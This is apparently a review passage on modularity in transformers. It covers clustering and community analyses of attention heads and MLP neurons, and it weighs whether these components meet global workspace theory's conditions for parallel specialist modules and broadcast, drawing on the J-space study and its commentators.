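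The upstream measures largely agreed on which neurons belong together, as did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. In a language model, for example, two neurons might both respond to text about France, while one raises the logit of "Paris" and the other helps predict a French surname. An upstream measure would group them, but a downstream measure might not. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was also present in untrained networks, so it wasn't a product of learning.

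Dropout raised Q more than any other setting Lange and colleagues tried, although they had expected it to reduce modularity by spreading functions over many neurons. Q rose because dropout made neurons within a cluster behave like near-copies. They suggest that this may also explain why dropout makes weights more clusterable, as in the 2020 study. A high Q can therefore reflect redundancy more than a division into different functions.

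### Communities of attention heads

A graph of a transformer needs edges that run through the residual stream. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, computes them from the weights. If *W* is the matrix that describes what one component writes to the stream, and *R* the matrix that describes what a later component reads from it, their coupling is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert\, \lVert W \rVert}$$

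where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *C* is 0 if the reader can't detect anything the writer adds, and it is 1 only if both use the same single direction. For randomly oriented components, $C^2$ averages 1 divided by the width of the stream, or 1/768 in GPT-2 small. Each pair of heads has three couplings, because the earlier head can affect the later one's queries, keys or values.

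In seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, between 70% and 89% of these couplings between earlier and later attention heads were either much stronger or much weaker than random orientation would produce. In randomly initialized models, only 2% to 3% were that far from chance. In two Pythia models, strong couplings appeared within the first 1,000 training steps, while unusually weak ones developed only after that. These heads therefore learn to write in directions that certain later heads don't read, a kind of separation that a modular network needs.

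Random orientation is a poor threshold for drawing the graph, however, because 47% of the possible connections in GPT-2 small would be unusual in a random network and so count as edges. Wang instead compared each coupling with the typical one for the same kind of connection across the same number of layers, which identifies couplings that are unusual even in this trained network. This left 1,051 of 28,512 possible edges, or 3.7%.

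Wang then divided the heads with the Louvain method, which searches for a division with a high Q. It found five communities, which were stable over ten runs. Each community spans at least eight of the model's 12 layers, so the communities don't correspond to layers. One community of 30 heads contains all five induction heads and two of the three main name movers.

Wang tested this community by substituting an average for the information that each of its heads copied. This reduced the model's ability to predict the second copy of a random sequence by 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Replacing the output of only the five induction heads reduced it by 60.8%. The experiment gave similar results in six models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters.

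Grouping heads by their weights alone therefore produced a group that does most of the copying, which is strong evidence that some structural groups matter for a function. The evidence that the group forms a separate module is weaker. Wang chose this community because it contained the known induction heads, and did not test the other four. Wang concludes that the remaining 25 heads carry redundant machinery for induction, but the comparison with random sets doesn't isolate their contribution. A stronger control would remove the five induction heads together with 25 heads from other communities. The community also contains two name movers, so it probably does more than induction.

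The edges are also only possible connections, because the weights determine which signals a head can read but not which signals occur in real text. Wang cites a 2026 study by Xu that instead groups heads by how they are active together. Lange and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that the two methods would give the same groups.

### Groups of neurons inside MLP blocks

*Emergent modularity* is modular organization that appears during training without anyone designing it. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) looked for it in the MLP neurons of T5 (an ordinary transformer) and Switch Transformer (a mixture-of-experts model). They used 576 yes-or-no problems: 529 on telling apart two senses of a word, 39 on telling true facts from false ones, and eight on language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review.

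For each problem, one study found the 1% of neurons in each layer whose activation best separated the two answers. Problems of the same kind shared more of these neurons than problems of different kinds. In untrained models, the overlap was about 1% for problems of the same or different kinds. Some neurons separated the answers well for more than one kind of problem, particularly facts and tasks.

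Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the best neurons cluster together. They divided the neurons in each layer into 16 groups, or experts. Switch Transformer already has experts, but for T5 they used a method that groups neurons with correlated activity without changing the model's computation. They called an expert *functional* if it held more of the best neurons for a kind of problem than expected by chance, at a significance level of 0.001. The table gives the percentage of functional experts.

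| Model | Grouping of neurons | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer, untrained | Random | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Switch Transformer, trained | Random | 22.6 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| Switch Transformer, trained | Its own experts | 35.4 | 26.0 | 21.9 |
| T5, untrained | Random | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| T5, trained | Random | 25.2 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| T5, trained | Experts found afterwards | 33.8 | 21.4 | 12.0 |

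The random groupings are an essential control because, in the trained T5, a quarter of the random groups passed the test for word senses. The test assumes that the problems are independent, but the same neurons do well on many of them, so a group that happens to contain a few of these neurons passes easily. Compared with this baseline, the evidence is modest for word-sense experts and much clearer for experts in facts and tasks.

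The table does not include an untrained model whose neurons were grouped into experts after the fact. This matters because neurons that tend to be active together will often be good at the same problems, so the grouping itself could produce some of the concentration. Switch Transformer avoids this problem because its neurons were divided into experts before training, but its router sends different tokens to different experts during training, which encourages the experts to differ.

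In a causal test, Zhang and colleagues next divided each of T5's last four MLP blocks into 96 experts and added noise to the 10% that were best at four language tasks, or about 3% of all the experts in the model. Average accuracy fell by nearly 30%, to about the level of guessing. Noise in more than about 6% of the experts did more damage than noise in the same number of individually chosen neurons, which suggests that the neurons in an expert work together. The damage extended to five tasks that weren't used to select the experts. These experts are important for language tasks, but the experiment didn't test whether other abilities survived.

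In Switch Transformer, using only functional or only non-functional experts had a small effect. After further training on seven tasks, the model averaged 73.2 with all its experts, 74.5 with only the functional ones in the last four layers, and 72.8 with only non-functional ones. The non-functional experts alone therefore performed almost as well as the full set after this training.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the ranking of experts by skill settled after about 15% of training, while the ranking of individual neurons took about 75%. A group's average changes less than a single neuron's score, but random groups of neurons also took longer to settle than the experts did. However, the experimenters grouped T5's neurons according to the finished model, which favours groups that stay together until the end.

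In *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023) split MLP blocks in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama models into experts by clustering the neurons' keys. They then fine-tuned each model on new tasks with only a quarter or half of the experts active at a time. Some experts were active mainly on certain tasks, while a few were active on nearly all eight tasks.

Training GPT-2 XL with its blocks split into experts raised its average score on the eight tasks from 84.6 to 85.5. The gain remained when Qiu and colleagues merged the experts back into ordinary blocks after training, and splitting the blocks only after training gave no average benefit. The split therefore helped the model learn, but this isn't evidence that the experts work as separate modules when the model runs.

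### Separating neurons by subject

*Neuron separability* is the extent to which an experimenter can remove the neurons for one kind of material without harming the model on others. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman measured it in an image transformer and in Mistral 7B in *Modularity in Transformers* (2024). They compared each neuron's average activity on one kind of text with its activity on a general collection, then removed the neurons most specific to that kind until next-token accuracy on it fell to about 80% of its usual level. In Mistral, this meant removing 3.4% of the MLP neurons on average.

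Removing the neurons selected for biomedical articles lowered accuracy on professional medicine questions to 65% of its usual level, but accuracy on computer code only to 96%. Most other pairs of unrelated subjects showed similarly small effects. In other cases the selection clearly failed. For example, removing the neurons selected for philosophy papers lowered accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44%, while removing those selected for the proceedings themselves lowered it only to 78%. Neurons are selected only by their activity, so the method can miss some that the model depends on.

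Pochinkov and colleagues then selected neurons for each subject in the same way from a copy of the model with random weights. The pattern of overlap between subjects was surprisingly similar to that in the trained model. In Mistral, training generally lowered the overlaps but kept or increased those between related sources, such as two collections of medical text.

They see this as evidence for a weak form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a network's random starting weights already contain small subnetworks suited to the task. A simpler possibility is that two collections of medical text contain many of the same tokens, which activate many of the same neurons in any network. An overlap between the neurons for two subjects is therefore evidence of learned organization only to the extent that it differs from the overlap in an untrained model. The comparison used one randomly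 initialized copy of each model and little statistical analysis, so it doesn't give a precise estimate of that difference.

They also divided each block into clusters of neurons with similar input weights, 128 per block in Mistral. The neurons for a subject were more concentrated in a few clusters in the trained model than in the untrained one. Clusters and subjects matched better in Mistral's early and late layers than in its middle layers, where Han and colleagues, studying other models, found many of the neurons for their reasoning domains. Clusters based on weights may therefore be a poor guide to function in some of the most functionally important layers.

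### How many groups?

The number of groups also determines what size of module a method can find. Filan and colleagues got similar results with different numbers of clusters, except when they divided a network into only two. But fixed groups of equal size can hide a small module. With 128 clusters per block, each cluster in Mistral contains 112 neurons from a single layer, so the method can't isolate a module of ten neurons or one that spans layers.

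Maximizing Q determines the number of groups, but it tends to merge small groups in a large network. Suppose ten triangles form a ring, with one edge joining each to the next. With each triangle as its own group, Q = 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65. Merging neighbouring triangles into five pairs raises Q to 0.875 − 0.20 = 0.675, although each triangle is as distinct as before. Some methods therefore include a resolution setting that adjusts the weight of the second term. Doubling that weight gives the separate triangles the higher score, 0.55 against 0.475 for the pairs.

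*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) varies this kind of setting to search for groups of any size in Llama 3.1 8B. It identifies the MLP neurons that most influence the prediction on each of ten million prompts, connects neurons that are often influential together, and finds communities in the resulting graph at several resolutions. It then tests each community on new prompts. A community is *necessary* if removing it substantially changes the prediction, and *sufficient* if keeping it while removing the other MLP neurons in the same layers largely preserves the prediction.

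One community for predicting the article "an" has six neurons. Removing them changed the model's predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99. If the model had been almost certain of "an" and the divergence is in natural units, the probability of "an" would have fallen below 1%. Keeping these six neurons, plus four that are always active, while removing the rest of the MLP computation in six layers gave a median of 0.053, which would leave the probability at about 95% under the same assumptions. The attention heads and the other layers still worked normally in both tests, so the six neurons are sufficient only in combination with those components.

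This separation is much sharper than any of the whole-network scores suggest. Q and the normalized cut assess a division of the entire network, including all the neurons that fit badly into any group, whereas a search over millions of prompts looks for the groups that stand out. Predicting "an" is also a much narrower task than recalling facts or reasoning about people. A transformer could contain many small, clearly separate groups like this one and still not divide cleanly into a few large ones.

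## Do heads and MLP blocks count as a workspace's parallel specialists?

A transformer might contain specialist modules even if no method divides it cleanly into groups, because its heads and blocks are already separate units that share one residual stream. The argument that these units are the modules of workspace theory has three premises:

1. Heads and MLP blocks are specialized.
2. They work in parallel.
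3. They read from and write to the residual stream, which serves as the workspace.

In some sense, attention heads and MLP blocks are specialized, work in parallel and broadcast their outputs, but workspace theorists usually mean something more demanding by these terms.

### How much does one head do?

Specialization has the most evidence. Examples include the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small and the heads in Mistral 7B that mostly write words about one subject. Many heads have several unrelated jobs, and a job can pass from one head to another during training, but GWT-1 doesn't require a module to have only one job or to keep it for long.

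A bigger obstacle is how little a head computes, since the Eleos commentary requires modules that can do sophisticated internal work. For given attention weights, a head's output is a linear function of the vectors it attends to, so it can only select, rescale and re-encode parts of them. The processors in workspace theories do much more, such as comparing a number with five when the person isn't aware of having seen the number. GPT-2 small needs a chain of heads over several layers, with help from MLP blocks, even to choose between "Mary" and "John".

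An MLP block does more computation than an attention head, but its neurons all respond to the same input at once, so none can use another's result. A block also lacks a distinct function, because it contains neurons for different domains. Heads come closer than blocks to having a distinct function but are further from doing substantial processing, so neither clearly does both.

If GWT-1 is read as setting no minimum amount of processing, a single head qualifies, but so does a filter that detects vertical edges in the first layer of an image classifier. Almost any neural network would then meet the condition, so it would help little in deciding which networks resemble a global workspace.

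### Parallel work within a layer

Heads in the same layer work in parallel, but the modules that workspace theorists describe carry out whole processes that overlap in time, and each process may or may not deliver its result to the workspace. A head finishes after one step, and only later parts of the network can use its result. The name movers in layer 9 of GPT-2 small depend on the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8, so the two groups don't work in parallel.

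Two chains of computation that pass through the same layers without depending on each other would be a closer match to a workspace's parallel specialists. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report some evidence of such chains in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's study of the J-space, the representations that a model is poised to put into words.

In one experiment that Dehaene and Naccache describe, the model read a passage in Spanish and the experimenters replaced the J-space representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When questioned, the model said the passage was in French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, and named the franc as the currency before the euro. But it continued the passage in Spanish, so whatever kept it writing in Spanish was running alongside the J-space and didn't depend on the replaced representation.

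Suppressing the strongest J-space representations across many layers had a similarly selective effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a sentence was acceptable, classified sentiment and extracted an answer from a passage about as well as before, but its accuracy on questions that require two steps of reasoning fell almost to zero.

These results support parallel processing on the scale that workspace theorists mean. They don't show how the processing outside the J-space is organized, because one large automatic system would survive the suppression just as well as 20 separate modules. Telling these apart would require disabling one automatic ability and checking whether the others still work. Han and colleagues came closest to this test. They removed the neurons for a language task and found that this harmed other language tasks far more than tasks in other domains.

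### Is the residual stream a workspace?

The residual stream has a fixed size, as a workspace should, but nothing controls which components write to it. In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads in a layer passes its output through 64 numbers, for a total of 768, the full width of the stream. Across all layers, 144 heads write 9,216 numbers into those 768 dimensions, and the MLP blocks add more. Some of this output has to overlap, yet the model adds all of it to the stream. Attention selects which positions a head copies from, but not which heads can write.

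Information in the stream also isn't necessarily available to every component. If a head's query, key and value matrices all map a certain direction to zero, nothing another component writes in that direction affects the head. In trained models, most pairs of earlier and later heads are connected either much more strongly or much more weakly than they would be if randomly oriented. The stream therefore works partly as a set of many private channels between particular components.

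Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast workspace theory's architecture with a *pairwise* one, in which modules send information directly to one another instead of pooling it. Direct connections between modules don't by themselves rule out a workspace. Eric Schwitzgebel, for example, describes modules that may exchange some information outside the workspace. But a workspace also needs a shared part.

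### The layer dilemma

Butlin and colleagues raise the most direct objection to the argument, which is that the modules pose a problem whether they occupy one layer or several. If each module is confined to one layer, it gets no broadcast back from the workspace, because information only flows upward through the layers. If modules span several layers, nothing clearly separates them from the residual stream, so it is hard to tell the workspace from its specialists.

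Neel Nanda's commentary on the J-space study uses the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". If the model works out "France" in layer 10, the MLP block in layer 20 can use this to recall "Paris". The block in layer 5 can't contribute, even if it also stores the link between France and Paris, because it has already run. In workspace theory, "France" would reach the same memory system that had just supplied it, and the workspace could query that system again.

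Attention to earlier tokens doesn't give early layers access to the output of later ones. When layer 5 runs at the next token, its heads can look back at earlier positions, but they can read only what the layers below them wrote there, so a result from layer 10 is unavailable to them at any position.

### Ways around the dilemma

One reply is that depth can substitute for feedback. Gurnee and colleagues note that a network without loops can reproduce one step of a looping network's computation per layer. A looping network is the special case in which every layer has the same weights. A specialist could therefore exist as several copies at different depths, each reading what the copies below it helped produce.

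Butlin and colleagues already accept a version of this reply. They require only *algorithmic recurrence*, in which layers with shared weights repeat the same operations, rather than physical feedback loops. Most transformers don't share weights between layers, so training would have to produce approximate copies. The heads found so far fit this only partly. Qwen2.5 models have induction heads at several depths, but some of the later heads use context to choose among continuations and the earlier ones don't, so those later heads aren't copies of the earlier ones. For factual recall, the model would have to store a fact, such as the link between France and Paris, in several layers. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, which is compatible with this reply, but nobody has shown that a model uses the copies one after another, as the reply requires.

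Another reply is that the model's own text is part of the loop. Each token the model writes becomes input to the lowest layer, so it eventually reaches every head and block. Dehaene and Naccache mention this as one reason the lack of recurrence may matter less than it seems, and Gurnee and colleagues think it may be reasonable to regard writing and rereading tokens as one way the model uses its workspace. In their experiments, suppressing the J-space hurt performance on mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, as one would expect if the text did some of what the J-space otherwise does.

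This loop carries little information, however. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the J-space typically contains about 25 active representations at a single position and layer. Anything the model doesn't write never reaches the early layers. Counting the loop as a broadcast also changes the candidate for a workspace from the model alone to the model together with its text.

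The dilemma is also weaker if the workspace is only a small part of the stream. A module could then span many layers, use the rest of the stream for its internal work, and still be distinguishable from the workspace. The J-space is a candidate for such a part, since it explains less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. But it has little recognizable content in roughly the first third of the layers, so the components that first process the input would still receive no broadcast. That conflicts with GWT-3, although Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's weaker condition could allow a workspace that begins a third of the way through the layers.

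### The heads that broadcast the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues find the J-space with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, they compute how a small change to the residual stream *h* at one position *t* affects the final stream at the same position and later ones, $t'$, and average this over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}$$

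Multiplying this matrix by the unembedding matrix gives one direction per token in the vocabulary. Adding the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "spider" now or later. The averaging favours what the model could say in many contexts over what it happens to say in one. The J-space consists of the vectors that combine a few of these directions.

To test whether some attention heads specialize in relaying these directions between positions, they gave each head *H* two scores based only on its output-value matrix. The *gain* measures how strongly the head transmits the directions *v* in a set *P*:

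$$\text{gain}(H) = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert W_{OV}\, v \rVert \text{ over } P}{\text{average of } \lVert W_{OV}\, r \rVert \text{ over random directions } r}$$

*Label preservation* measures whether the head keeps the directions distinct. Suppose *P* contains directions for "dog", "fish" and "red". If the head receives "dog" and writes a vector that is more similar to "dog" than to the other two, it gets 1. If "fish" is the closest match and "dog" comes second, it gets 1/2. The score averages these values over all the directions and compares the result with the same measure on random directions, so a head that copies every direction equally well scores zero.

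They ranked the heads on each score, kept each head's worse rank, and selected the best 1% of the heads in the workspace layers, so a head ranked third for gain but fortieth for label preservation counted as fortieth. These "broadcast heads" scored far higher on J-space directions than the best heads for any comparison set scored on that set. One comparison set was the same directions randomly rotated, which preserves the angles between them, so their geometry alone doesn't explain the result.

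The experimenters then set the broadcast heads' outputs to zero and compared the result with ablating equally many random heads from the same layers.

| Measure | Broadcast heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 J-space tokens that remain, at the most affected middle layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the predicted next token changes | 5% | 2% |

In a further test, the researchers inserted a concept into the model's activations and asked the model to report it. The model did so in 54% of cases normally and in 9% with the broadcast heads ablated. Ablating random heads did not reduce the rate. The selection favoured heads whose weights transmit J-space contents, so the loss of those contents is unsurprising. The drop in reports is more informative because the selection did not use the model's behaviour.

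The Eleos researchers consider the evidence from the broadcast heads inconclusive for now. The scores are averages, so a head could score well while relaying only part of the J-space, or relaying it imprecisely. They also note that the method is designed to find directions that strongly influence later text, so these directions can be expected to have large effects inside the model too.

If the result holds up, it is a clear case of specialization among attention heads, but it supports the existence of a workspace's broadcast mechanism rather than its specialists. The broadcast heads carry the workspace's contents from place to place, so their counterparts in the brain would be the long-distance neurons that connect the modules. The modules would be whatever produces and uses those contents. General-purpose mover heads raise the same difficulty, because moving information that other components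 have selected is closer to a workspace's job than a specialist's.

MLP blocks look more like recipients. Gurnee and colleagues fed directions into the next MLP block and found that, in the workspace layers, it amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. It amplified a typical neuron's output direction no more than a random one. This fits the idea that many neurons read the J-space, though the researchers tested the directions one at a time, outside any real text.

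They write that transformers have "no obviously separable input processors", and say they have no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of encapsulated modules with specific functions. They also don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space, so it's unclear whether modules compete for entry, which is a large part of what workspace theorists say modules do.

### How the commentators interpret the missing modules

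Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They point out that a transformer starts training with no separation between encapsulated modules and a workspace, and they believe that one emerges during training because it is useful for flexible planning. This belief goes beyond the results, because Gurnee and colleagues found a difference between J-space processing and other processing but did not find that the other processing is divided into encapsulated modules.

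Dehaene and Naccache acknowledge that, in their theory, the brain's workspace has its own neurons, whereas the J-space shares its units with everything else in the residual stream. They think the brain's physical constraints probably favoured dedicated cells, and that such details matter little for whether a machine can process information consciously. By the same reasoning, the lack of dedicated modules could matter little too, but only if the modules exist as overlapping patterns of activity and weights, and nobody has yet identified a full set of these.

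The Eleos researchers separate three claims that are easy to run together:

- **Privileged set:** some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- **Privileged stream:** those representations form a unified whole, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what effects it has.
- **Workspace:** the stream also has the structure that global workspace theory describes, including modules and broadcast to all of them.

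They find strong support for a privileged set and suggestive evidence for a privileged stream. They propose that, instead of modules, language models may contain many circuits that vary widely in how sophisticated they are and how integrated they are with one another. A privileged stream could still influence many of these circuits, but it might not integrate and coordinate them as a workspace does. They don't object to calling the J-space a "global workspace" and aren't especially concerned about whether a language model meets every architectural requirement of the theory.

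This picture of many circuits fits the evidence from interpretability better than a picture of modules does. The community of six neurons that predicts "an" is sharply separate, while the components for names overlap heavily with those for colours, so no single level of organization accounts for both cases.

Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, offers no strong opinion on whether the J-space is analogous to a global workspace. He and his students reproduced several of the main findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, though its layers divided less cleanly into bands. They couldn't reproduce the poetry and arithmetic results, perhaps because of experimental errors or the weaker model. The experiments he lists don't include the search for broadcast heads, so the evidence for that result still comes from the original study.

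### Other candidates

If single heads and MLP blocks are poor candidates for specialists, larger or smaller units might fit better. The table compares seven candidates on the conditions that are hardest to meet.

| Candidate | Distinct function | Processing of its own | Separate from other candidates | Can receive the broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | Some heads | One matching step | Within its layer | Only from lower layers |
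| MLP block | Rarely | Many neurons, one step | Depends on the heads before it | Only from lower layers |
| Circuit | Yes, for the task that identified it | Several steps | Often shares heads | Its later parts can |
| Group of similar heads | Yes, one operation | One step per head | Other components may do the same job | Its higher members can |
| Feature | Yes | None, it is a result | Shares dimensions | Does not apply |
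| Expert in a mixture-of-experts layer | Weak evidence | One step | Has its own weights | Only from lower layers |
| Neurons for one domain | Yes, broadly | Several steps possible | Mostly | Those in higher layers can |

Circuits perform the most recognizable tasks, such as choosing between two names. But researchers choose a task first and then look for the circuit that performs it, and the heads in that circuit also take part in other tasks. In GPT-2 medium, the circuits for names and colours share most of their heads, so they are hardly independent specialists.

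Groups of similar heads, such as all the induction heads in a model, are more stable than their members. A group can keep its function even when training moves that function to a different head, and its heads in later layers can respond to the output of those in earlier layers. The drawback is that the group, like mover heads, specializes in an operation, such as continuing a repeated pattern, rather than a kind of information.

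Mixture-of-experts layers look modular because their experts have separate weights, but they reverse the order of events in workspace theory. In the theory, many modules process information at once and then compete to have their results broadcast. In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router chooses which experts will process a token before any of them runs, so the unchosen experts produce no results that could compete. Each expert also sits in a single layer, so the layer dilemma applies to it as well.

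The sets of neurons for language, formal, physical and social reasoning are probably the best match for parallel specialists. Removing one set mostly harms its own domain, and each set is distributed over many layers, which could allow several steps of processing. However, under heavy suppression of the J-space, a model can still judge whether a sentence is acceptable but can't do multi-step reasoning. A language module could therefore plausibly work without the workspace, while the neurons for formal reasoning may belong partly to the workspace's own processing rather than to a specialist that the workspace uses. Testing this would require suppressing the J-space and testing each domain's neurons in the same model, but the two studies used different models.

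### Do the details of the modules matter?

If Butlin and colleagues are right that the integration of modules matters more than their exact characteristics, much of the difficulty in counting heads and blocks as specialists doesn't matter. The system only needs some processes that can run without the workspace and can also use its contents. The experiment with the Spanish passage is evidence of both, because one change in the J-space altered the answers to several different questions while the automatic continuation went on as before.

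However, the evidence for the theory gives limited support to this view of modules. Most of it comes from comparing conscious and unconscious processing in people, who have the same modules in both cases. These comparisons can show that broadcast makes a difference, but not which properties of the modules consciousness also requires. The Eleos researchers argue more generally that a theory built to separate conscious from unconscious states in humans may leave out conditions that humans always meet but an AI system might not.

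Some of those conditions could concern which modules the system has. Butlin and colleagues ask whether consciousness requires a specific set of modules, and the Eleos commentary mentions emotions, action selection, and senses that monitor the body as candidates. If any of these were necessary, showing that attention heads specialize in copying or recall would not be enough, even if the heads fully met the other conditions.

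Integration may also mean different things in the two cases. Dehaene and Naccache describe conscious access as having evolved to break down the separation between modules, so that processors that otherwise work alone can share information. A transformer's components share a stream from the start. In Nanda's account of the J-space, if many circuits produce and use the concept "basketball", it is efficient for them all to represent it by the same direction, much as programmers agree on a standard interface between parts of their code. This requires many components that write and read the concept, but they don't have to be independent specialists. A model could therefore develop a shared store with several of the workspace's functions without having had separate modules to connect.
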